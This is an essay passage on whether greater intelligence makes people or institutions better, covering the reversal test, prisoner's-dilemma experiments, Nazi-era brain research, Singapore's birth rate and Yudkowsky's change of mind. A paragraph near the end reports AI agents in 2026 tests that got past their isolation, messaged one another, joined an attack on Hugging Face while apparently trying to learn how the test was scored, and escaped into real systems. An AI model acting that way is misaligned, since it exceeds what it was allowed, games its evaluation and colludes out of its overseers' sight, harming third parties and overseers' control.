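Evolution has had a long time to adjust the size of the heart to the size of the body, so there is good reason to think a larger or smaller heart would be worse. Bostrom and Ord don't think this argument works for intelligence. Brains use a lot of energy, which mattered more when food was scarce, and our ancestors didn't need intelligence for tasks like reading contracts. Evolution also selects for having descendants rather than living well.

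They also consider the danger of the unknown, and reply that the unknown includes benefits. A tribe of *Australopithecus* deciding whether to become as intelligent as modern humans could not have foreseen medicine or poetry. As with lumpenspace's argument about our ancestors, we are judging the change by tastes it helped to produce, though the tribe would presumably have welcomed medicine.

Persson and Savulescu's claim that science is worse "in one respect" easily passes the test, because the test is about overall consequences. Their stronger claim needs a defence, and one is available. If everybody became less intelligent tomorrow, the people looking after existing nuclear weapons would make more mistakes, and if everybody became more intelligent, somebody might invent something worse. A small change in either direction could therefore be dangerous, and this would not be a coincidence,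 because inventions outlast the intelligence that produced them. This explanation still requires new weapons to arrive faster than new defences, which nobody has shown. Clarke (2016) also argues that Bostrom and Ord overlooked a way to meet the test's burden of proof, and that the test is useful in fewer situations than they thought.

Bostrom and Ord have a second version, the double reversal test, for people who worry about the disruption a change would cause. Suppose a poison that nobody can remove gets into the water. It will slightly damage everyone's brain, but a safe gene therapy can raise intelligence just enough to offset the damage. Surely we should use the therapy. Many years later the poison starts to disappear, so people will end up more intelligent than they were before the poisoning. Bostrom and Ord ask whether we should then put poison back in the water to prevent this.

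Almost everyone would say no. Bostrom and Ord infer that if the higher level of intelligence is good in this story, reaching it by enhancement would also be good in a world where nobody had poisoned the water.

The story is effective against someone who simply likes things as they are. But part of our horror probably comes from poisoning people, which would be wrong even if the consequences were fine. And someone who seriously expected the recovery to lead to a catastrophe might want to do something about it, even if they would not use poison.

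Both tests work best for small changes. Bostrom and Ord acknowledge that the result is less definite for a very large increase in intelligence, since the best level could easily lie between the present one and the proposed one. The tests are also about consequences, so they don't show that intelligence is good in itself. Someone who valued intelligence only for its usefulness would still refuse to eat lead paint.

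### Do cleverer people cooperate more?

If greater intelligence made people cooperate, that would weaken the claim that we can make people cleverer without making them better. The economists Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2016) tested this in *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* with 792 people, nearly all of them students who had never taken game theory. In the central experiment, participants took an intelligence test that involved completing visual patterns. Two days later the economists put high scorers in one room and low scorers in another, without telling them why, and had them play a game for money.

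The game was a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players each chose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperated, they got 48 points each, and if both defected, they got 25 each. If only one defected, the defector got 50 and the other got 12. After each round, there was a 75% chance that the same pair would play again. Otherwise, they moved on to new partners.

The high scorers and the low scorers began with similar rates of cooperation. The high scorers' rate then rose to between 80% and 90%, while the low scorers' rate stayed at about 40%. As a result, the high scorers earned more per round.

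This is weak evidence that intelligent people are nicer, because when the economists ran the game with only a 50% chance of another round, cooperation was low in both groups. The exception was one session of high scorers, in which it rose.

The points explain why. With a 75% chance of continuing, a pair plays four rounds on average, and with a 50% chance it plays two. Suppose a player either always defects or cooperates until the partner defects and then defects for good. The average totals are:

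| | Partner cooperates until betrayed | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Long game: cooperate until betrayed | 192 | 87 |
| Long game: always defect | 125 | 100 |
| Short game: cooperate until betrayed | 96 | 37 |
| Short game: always defect | 75 | 50 |

In the long game, starting with cooperation gains 67 points against a cooperative partner and loses 13 against a defector, so it raises a player's expected score if the chance that the partner is cooperative is above about 16%. In the short game it gains only 21 points and still loses 13, so the chance has to be above about 38%. The economists estimate that late in the sessions, always defecting made up only 4% of high scorers' play in the long game, compared with 44% of low scorers' play. In the short game the figures were 60% and 77%. High scorers mostly cooperated in the long game and often stopped in the short game, where cooperating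 was riskier.

The low scorers' main problem was consistency. After a round in which both players had cooperated, they were more likely to take the two extra points for defecting, which lost them far more later. In a different game, where defecting brought no immediate gain, the two groups did about equally well.

Afterwards the economists asked people whether they had cooperated because it was right or because it felt nice, and found no significant difference between the groups. Agreeable people, who tend to be trusting and altruistic, did cooperate about 10 percentage points more often in the first round, but this gap mostly faded as everyone gained experience.

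So intelligence seems to have helped people get what they wanted, which in this game was money. It happened to help their partners too, because the rules made cooperation good for both, and it affected nobody else. A price-fixing cartel is also a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each firm could win customers by cutting its price, but they all make more money if none of them does. Cleverer managers would probably keep the agreement going for longer, which would keep prices high for customers.

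The experiment is also weak evidence about the people who worry Persson and Savulescu, because someone who plans to release a virus doesn't expect to meet the victims again and earn more by treating them well.

*Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues, 2023) reports a later experiment on what happens when people know how clever their partners are. It had 430 participants in Germany, 100 of whom played the same prisoner's dilemma with a 75% chance of continuing. In some sessions, each player saw their own test score and a narrow range containing their partner's.

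When the scores were visible, the odds that the higher scorer in a pair would start by cooperating fell by almost 80%. Odds exaggerate the change, but the estimated drop in probability was still substantial, at about 12.5 percentage points. The lower scorers changed less and lost about 2.3 points in an average opening round. The researchers think the higher scorers didn't trust the lower scorers because they expected them to play badly.

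Other participants played a game in which two people do well only if they agree on one of two outcomes, and each prefers a different one. When the gap between the two prizes was small, players who knew that they had the higher score insisted on their own favourite more often, and the lower scorers got theirs less often. The higher scorers didn't benefit from insisting, because the pairs also reached agreement less often. When the researchers made the prizes more unequal, the higher scorers stopped insisting more often.

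The stakes were small, and expecting a partner to make mistakes isn't the same as wishing them harm. Still, the results weaken the hope that enhanced people would automatically treat everyone else well. The clever players in the first experiment mostly faced people like themselves without knowing it, but if only some people could afford enhancement, the enhanced would know who hadn't had it.

### Clever people and unwelcome numbers

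Harris expects better reasoning to correct prejudice. This depends on people using their reasoning when they might not like the answer.

Dan Kahan and colleagues tested this in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2017). They measured how good 1,111 American adults were with numbers, then gave some of them invented results from a trial of a skin cream. Among patients who used the cream, 223 got better and 75 got worse. Among those who didn't, 107 got better and 21 got worse. The cream seems to do harm, because 75% of the patients who used it improved, compared with 84% of those who didn't. But many people see the 223 and conclude that the cream works.

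People who were good with numbers got this right more often. Other participants saw the same numbers presented as the results of a ban on carrying concealed handguns, and had to say whether crime had gone up or down. For them, being good with numbers helped much more when the right answer suited their politics. The liberals and conservatives best able to read the data disagreed about it most.

Kahan and his colleagues think that numerate people accept the quick answer when they like it and do the harder calculation when they don't. If so, they look hardest for mistakes in evidence against their own side. A more innocent explanation for some of this is that a person who has read several studies that found gun bans effective has a reason to double-check one that found the opposite, just as a chemist would recheck an experiment that seemed to turn lead into gold.

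The finding may not hold up. Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand (2023) found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large, representative American sample. If they are right, people who are good with numbers are neither more nor less biased by their politics than anyone else.

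## Institutions that raise intelligence and do harm

Universities, companies and ministries can do far more damage than the participants in Kahan's experiment could do by misreading a table, because they employ thousands of capable people and act on what those people find out. An institution may raise its members' intelligence, in the sense that they can solve problems this year that they couldn't solve last year, and still leave the world worse off.

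An institution that raises intelligence can do harm through the ends it serves, through what it uses up (depletion), or through a capability that it lets out and can't control (release). A chemistry laboratory, for example, might work for a poisoner, so that every advance serves a bad end. It might get its results by working its chemists so hard that they all leave the profession by forty, with nobody left to train the next generation. Or it might serve good ends, look after its staff, and publish a method for making something that nobody knows how to clean up.

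Fixing one of these problems may not fix the others. If a children's hospital bought the laboratory from the poisoner, the laboratory would serve better ends, but its chemists could still burn out or publish something disastrous.

### Ends: the Kaiser Wilhelm Society

The Kaiser Wilhelm Society ran some of Germany's best research institutes from 1911 until after the Second World War, when the Max Planck Society succeeded it. In December 1938, researchers at its chemistry institute in Berlin found that neutrons could split uranium atoms. The Max Planck Institute of Psychiatry writes in its *History* that its predecessor in Munich set new standards in psychiatry and neurobiology, and that many doctors and researchers there cooperated with the Nazi regime and shared its ideology.

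Pathologists in Munich and at the society's institute for brain research in Berlin had collected brains since the 1920s. They needed a supply of brains for ordinary, useful work, in which they compared very thin slices of healthy and diseased tissue under a microscope.

In 1939 the Nazi state began killing patients in psychiatric hospitals and care homes, and called this "euthanasia". According to the Max Planck Society's *Historical project on victim research*, staff murdered around 5,000 children with drug overdoses, and in 1940 and 1941 the state deported more than 70,000 psychiatric patients to killing centres. The programme killed about 260,000 people in German-controlled territory. Both institutes received large numbers of the victims' brains.

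The Max Planck Society has spent €5 million since 2017 identifying the people whose brains two institutes collected. Its *Victims database goes online* (2025) presents the first results. The institutes took brains or tissue from at least 1,350 "euthanasia" victims, about half of them children under ten. Historians also traced specimens from 314 other people, including prisoners of war, forced labourers and people condemned by Nazi courts. They found several hundred more cases in which a brain was removed but never entered the main collections.

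The database covers victims of Nazi medicine in general, not only those whose brains reached the two institutes. It listed 30,250 people in August 2025. Paul Weindling, the historian who began it, later put the number at almost 32,000 in Leopoldina's *An empirical basis for Nazi coercion research for the first time*.

Weindling also describes how military pathologists chose brains after autopsies and sent them to medical academies in Berlin, which passed them on. Julius Hallervorden, who led the Berlin institute's neuropathology department, wanted to know what typhus does to the brain. In 1940 and 1941, German doctors were stepping up typhus research in occupied Poland, and most of the brains he received came from Polish Jews.

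A doctor in a decent hospital might ask what typhus does to the brain, and the answer could help patients. So the danger of these institutes came partly from the state, which wanted certain people dead, and partly from the scientists, who let their wish to understand more override everything else. Someone who puts increasing understanding above every other aim would not have objected to the deliveries.

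The Max Planck Society calls the researchers accomplices as well as beneficiaries, despite the excuse that the pathologists killed nobody and only studied people who were already dead. It says their work helped give the killings scientific legitimacy. A hospital director with doubts about sending patients away could tell himself that respected professors thought something valuable would come of it. Researchers also made some victims suffer while they were alive. Weindling's colleagues found brain samples from three children from South Tyrol whom doctors had first used in tuberculosis vaccine research.

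Another reply is that Nazi science was bad science, so the society wasn't really becoming more intelligent. Much of it was bad, and in some ways the society was becoming less intelligent. Racial theory led researchers to see things that weren't there, and the regime drove out Jewish scientists whom the institutes badly needed. The physicist Lise Meitner, who had worked on uranium at the chemistry institute for years, had to flee Germany five months before her colleagues there split the atom.

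The brain collections are harder to dismiss. Researchers went on using many of the specimens in research and teaching long after 1945, and the Max Planck Society believes that the misuse continued into the 1970s. They would hardly have kept using specimens that taught them nothing. Saying that real knowledge can't come out of such a crime is like saying that the thieving accountant isn't really clever, because both reserve a word of praise for acceptable conduct without changing the facts.

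Staff at the institutes could notice and correct many mistakes, such as a slice that was too thick or a doubtful diagnosis. But like the interrogator who kept careful records, they had no procedure that let the people whose tissue was on the slides object.

### Depletion: "IQ Shredders"

Land's post "IQ Shredders" describes a place that attracts clever people and then, in effect, uses them up. Land took the name from a fellow blogger, Spandrell, who had applied it to Singapore. Isegoria's *IQ Shredders* (2014) reproduces the argument. A model shredder is orderly enough that talented people want to live there, and its immigration policy selects for them. Its economy gets as much work as possible out of every adult and sells specialised services to the rest of the world. Land considers Hong Kong and Singapore the most advanced examples of the kind of society he favours, so the argument embarrasses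 his own side most.

The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Able people move to Singapore.
2. They have fewer children there than they would have had elsewhere.
3. Ability is partly genetic, so the missing children would have been abler than average.
4. Singapore therefore lowers the ability of future generations, and the better it does economically, the more people it draws in.

Land offers a "hard-core capitalist" answer, which is to turn the human species into self-improving robotic capital before the supply of clever people runs out. He doesn't expect other reactionaries to like it.

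Spandrell's evidence was Singapore's fertility rate, given as 0.78 children per woman. Salvo's *Elegy for the Lion City*, from around 2012, takes the same figure from the CIA World Factbook. The figure seems to have been much too low, since The Straits Times' *What is total fertility rate?* (2026) gives a rate of 1.24 for 2015.

Singapore's fertility rate has since fallen most of the way to Spandrell's number. The government's *Latest News & Data* (SingStat, 2026) puts the rate among residents at 0.87 in 2025, down from 0.97 in 2024. Tan (2026) reports in *Singapore births fall to lowest since independence* that 29,864 babies were born in 2025, 11.4% fewer than in 2024.

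A population needs about 2.1 children per woman to replace itself without immigration. At Singapore's rate of 0.87, 100 residents, half of them women, will have about 44 children (50 × 0.87) and, if half of those children are girls, about 19 grandchildren (22 × 0.87). *S'pore's fertility rate sinks to new low of 0.87* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that deputy prime minister Gan Kim Yong gave parliament the same two numbers. His government plans to grant citizenship to 25,000 to 30,000 people a year for the next five years, while staying selective. The first step of the argument therefore still looks right.

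The second step needs a comparison with how many children the same people would have had elsewhere, which the fertility rate doesn't provide. Spandrell, commenting under Isegoria's post, says that Singaporeans are the sort of people who would have three children in a middle-sized American town. That may be true, but many of Singapore's immigrants come from China and India, and a graduate who stayed in Shanghai might well have had no children. People who move to a rich, expensive city may also want a family less than those who stay at home, in which case they would have had small families anyway.

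The claim about heredity is the most disputed. *The Problem With Singapore* (Pollack, 2015) takes the "high heritability" of intelligence and diligence as given, and compares Singapore to a black hole that removes intelligent, diligent people's genes from the human future. Heritability is the share of the variation within a population that is associated with genetic differences, under that population's living conditions. It can be high while the average changes for other reasons. Height is very heritable, yet people in many countries grew much taller in the twentieth century because they ate better. Average scores on intelligence tests also rose in many countries during that century, much too fast for genes to explain.

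Dan Kurt, one of Isegoria's commenters, called the argument a fallacy because most very clever people have parents who are only fairly clever. He imagined that a single gene makes the difference, and that the cleverest 7% of people carry two copies of its "smart" version. Then about 26% of all copies of the gene are the smart version (√0.07 ≈ 0.26), and nearly 39% of people carry exactly one smart copy (2 × 0.26 × 0.74). Kurt gives this second figure as 26%, apparently confusing copies with people. The people with one smart copy would still have clever children even if the cleverest people had none.

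Another commenter, the pseudonymous writer Gwern, replied that this doesn't remove the pressure. If the ablest people have fewer children, the genes that contribute to their ability become rarer, whether there is one such gene or thousands. Gwern is right about the direction of the effect, but it could be small even in Kurt's own model. If none of the cleverest 7% had any children, their share would fall to about 4.4% in the next generation. If only one in a hundred of them moved to a shredder, and those who moved had half as many children as they otherwise would, the share would fall to about 6.99%.

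Real genetics is much more complicated than this, as another commenter pointed out. Gwern wasn't very worried either, and expected genetic engineering and embryo selection (choosing among embryos by their genes) to arrive long before the shredders could do terrible damage.

Some geneticists think such hopes are overconfident. In a Mint article about embryo screening, Sasha Gusev, a statistical geneticist at Harvard Medical School, says its Silicon Valley enthusiasts seem to believe they succeeded because they have "good genes". Gusev wasn't discussing Singapore, and the remark doesn't show that genes have no effect. But "IQ Shredders" makes a similar inference when it treats the people a rich city lets in as a sample of the best human genes. Immigration officers see degrees and salaries, which also depend on schools, parents and luck.

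Singapore could still be using up something it needs even if every premise about heredity were false. Jean Yeung, a social scientist there, told The Straits Times that at the 2025 fertility rate and current levels of immigration, people aged 65 and over would rise from 20.7% of the population to between 26% and 29% by 2050. There would be fewer workers for each retired person, however clever the workers were. The same argument applies to a company that hires every good lecturer in a subject and later gets no graduate applicants because no good lecturers are left to teach them.

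A shredder may not raise intelligence at all. When an engineer moves from Chennai to Singapore, the average ability in Singapore may go up, but nobody has become any cleverer. She may get more done there with better equipment and colleagues, which is a real gain. But a city or a company can look as if it is moving towards intelligence just because it attracts intelligent people.

It is also unclear who has been harmed. An engineer who wanted one child, had one, and enjoyed her work is not worse off for having fewer children than a blogger thinks she should. The better complaint is on behalf of people who wanted a family but couldn't have one because of long hours and expensive flats.

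### Release: the Singularity Institute

In 2000, at age twenty, Yudkowsky helped found the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which aimed to bring about superintelligence as soon as possible. As a teenager he had accepted a version of the moral-knowledge argument: if anything is truly right, a superintelligence will find out what it is and do it. On that view, its builders don't have to choose good goals for it, and every year of delay causes unnecessary deaths.

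The institute is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Yudkowsky is famous for arguing that nobody should build a superintelligence with anything like current methods. In a series of blog posts in 2008, he explained how he changed his mind. In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, on Read the Sequences, he refers to his earlier selves by year, almost as if they were other people.

Yudkowsky's views changed slowly. By 2001 he was recommending that programmers make an AI "friendly" on purpose, but only as a precaution. He was still unsure whether a superintelligence could turn everything within its reach into paperclips. In 2002 he wrote a long paper on general intelligence that took the human mind as its model. When a reader, Emil Gilliam, asked whether he was keeping too close to the human pattern, he replied that a truly alien mind might be possible in theory, but would probably be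 too difficult for engineers to build because they wouldn't understand it. He now thinks people say this when they don't understand minds of any kind, just as someone who doesn't understand flight will insist that a flying machine needs feathers.

A science fiction story that he never finished finally changed his view. Its plot needed a physical effect that forced certain outcomes without any thought behind it. He already knew that human intelligence and natural selection steer events towards improbable results, but he had seen them as opposites because only intelligence has foresight. Adding a third example led him to look for what they had in common, and he settled on the idea of a process that restricts the future to a narrow range of possibilities.

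Intelligence stopped looking like a virtue to Yudkowsky once he saw it as a mechanism. He says that "smart was no longer a property, but an engine". He could now picture information coming in, a model predicting what each action would lead to, and another part scoring the predictions. Whoever builds the engine can put in any scoring rule, and the engine will steer towards whatever scores highest. He thinks the word "goals" had hidden this from him, because it makes people imagine somebody who wants things and might come to want wiser ones.

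Yudkowsky then reconsidered the AI he had designed in 1997. He decided that, as far as the design made sense at all, it would have wiped out humanity and filled the universe with general-purpose tools, with no goal to use them for: "computers without programs to run, stored energy without a use". He thought this future pointless. Land recommends something close to it when he says that drives such as efficiency and the pursuit of intelligence are the only real purposes.

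An unfinished story can't show what real minds will do, and Taylor's arguments suggest that the scoring rule may be harder to separate from the rest of a mind than Yudkowsky's picture implies. But the young Yudkowsky had assumed, without weighing probabilities, that great intelligence would lead to good goals on its own. One coherent example of an engine where it didn't was enough to show that he needed a reason for this assumption, though by his own count he took six years to notice.

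The institute planned to release a superintelligence but never built one. It may still have helped others pursue the idea, since an institution has even less control over what readers do with its ideas than over what it builds. Two founders of the AI company DeepMind met Peter Thiel, an early investor, through the institute's annual conference in 2010. By then Yudkowsky had been warning about superintelligence for years, but ambitious people who hear a warning that a machine could transform the world also learn that such a machine might be possible.

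In July 2026, OpenAI was testing large numbers of AI agents on hacking tasks and meant to keep each agent isolated from the others. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 of them had discovered a way to exchange messages, and that about 700 went on to join an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents seem mainly to have been trying to find out how the test was scored. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both announced that summer that their models had got out of test environments and into real computer systems, and that both paused some evaluations while they added safeguards. In November, Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources to report that many employees of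 the two companies no longer believed their most powerful models could be safely released. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. OpenAI said that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might hold back even to its own disadvantage, but also that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The attack on Hugging Face supports that last remark, since it involved a model that OpenAI had not released.

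### Can knowledge repair the harm it does?

The obvious defence of such institutions is that they also produce the knowledge that exposes and corrects harm. Historians documented what the brain institutes did. Singapore's own statisticians publish the birth rate. Yudkowsky found the mistake in his own design, and OpenAI let outside researchers read more than a thousand records of what its agents had done. A world with fewer inquiring institutions might have fewer crimes of this kind, but it would also be worse at discovering them.

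In the German case the defence is partly true. In 1984 the historian and journalist Götz Aly, working outside the Max Planck Society, proved that the Max Planck Institute for Brain Research still had specimens from "euthanasia" victims. Five years later he reported that the society had opposed his research. After the war the society had quietly absorbed the two institutes along with the researchers involved, and it now says it preferred concealment. In 1990 it buried around 150,000 specimens, thought to come from about 4,000 people, without finding out who most of them were.

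People inside the society later did better. In 2015 Heinz Wässle, a retired director of the brain research institute, found a hundred more specimens in the society's archives and soon recognised what they were. The next year, inspectors in Munich found others that should have been buried in 1990. The society then paid for the research that produced the database. Weindling's group matched information about victims' deaths with around 50,000 autopsies in a military archive, which took skill as well as patience.

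But the repair came very late, and Hallervorden died in 1965 without facing it. It restored the victims' names but could not undo their deaths. The skills that exposed the harm were mostly not the ones that had caused it. Aly needed documents, persistence and a newspaper willing to print what he found. More progress in brain pathology would not have supplied any of these, so "science corrects itself" gives pathologists credit that belongs to historians. The defence works here only because Germany had by then become a country where an outsider could embarrass a famous institution.

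Exposing a problem is a different task from repairing it. Singapore's government has measured the country's falling birth rate precisely and explained it to the public, but the rate has kept falling. Gan told parliament that the trend would eventually become practically impossible to reverse, because there would be fewer and fewer women of childbearing age.

Timing matters most for releases. Yudkowsky's correction was useful because his institute was nowhere near building anything. If he had been a much better engineer in 1997, he would have been just as wrong, and the world would have ended before he could write about his mistake in 2008.

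In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, the physicist and writer Michael Nielsen (2024) considers when knowledge can be relied on to keep up with the dangers it creates. After working on AI, he began to fear that it could end in disaster and wondered whether he should be doing science at all. He quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who argued in 1955 that useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that nobody can "separate the lions from the lambs". Von Neumann thought the best we could hope for was a long series of small, correct decisions, and he took some comfort from our record of coming through earlier tests.

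Nielsen shares some of that comfort. He thinks people have dealt surprisingly well with the problems technology has created, and he says he would probably leave the worry to later generations if superintelligence were not on the horizon. But he thinks superintelligence might create problems faster than we can solve them.

To see why speed matters, suppose science has left us with 20 unsolved dangers, and that each year it creates 10 more and solves 12.

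| | New dangers a year | Dangers solved a year | Unsolved after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present pace | 10 | 12 | 0 |
| Both ten times faster | 100 | 120 | 0 (after only one year) |
| Dangers ten times faster, solutions five times faster | 100 | 60 | 420 |

If intelligence speeds up everything equally, it helps the defence. But solutions often need things that intelligence can't hurry much. A vaccine trial has to wait to see who falls ill, and a parliament has to debate a law before passing it. Nielsen points out that science depends on facts that sometimes take a long time to observe. He still expects superintelligence to remove many of today's bottlenecks. Some of those will be bottlenecks that delay solutions, so nobody knows which row of the table would apply.

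The table also assumes that we survive each danger until we address it. Nielsen's main concern is what he calls a recipe for ruin, a cheap and simple method by which a small group with ordinary education and resources could do catastrophic damage to humanity. We don't know of one today. If one existed, its first use could do so much damage that learning from the mistake would be no use.

Whether a method is a recipe for ruin depends partly on what else people have. A germ that would devastate one population may do nothing to another that is already immune, and a missile is less frightening if somebody has already built a working shield. The order of discoveries therefore matters, and an institution that wants to rely on the defence should work on the shield before the missile. Nielsen allows that there may also be methods that no preparation could stop, and he thinks the only protection against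 those might be to hold back the branches of science that lead to them. The defence would then fail completely, because the knowledge needed to recognise the danger would itself be dangerous.

Nielsen doesn't prove that recipes for ruin exist. He says that people with different training have very different hunches about it, and that his own would take a whole culture to convey. He also admits that the case is awkward to make. Any route to disaster that we can describe in detail didn't take superhuman intelligence to find, a convincing warning would lead people to prevent what it predicted, and sensible people don't publish instructions. This may all be true, but it would also make a mistaken fear hard to refute. The engineer John Carmack, whom Nielsen respects, won't consider the question.

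Nielsen's argument is stronger against the common assumption that superintelligence will be safe if it does what it is told. He says that safety depends on how much power the system confers on itself or its user, and that a perfectly obedient one could do enormous damage for a doomsday cult. The example of the brain institutes in Berlin and Munich supports his point, because nothing about them was out of control. The couriers arrived, the staff labelled the slides, and, as Weindling says, both institutes found the arrangement very well organised.
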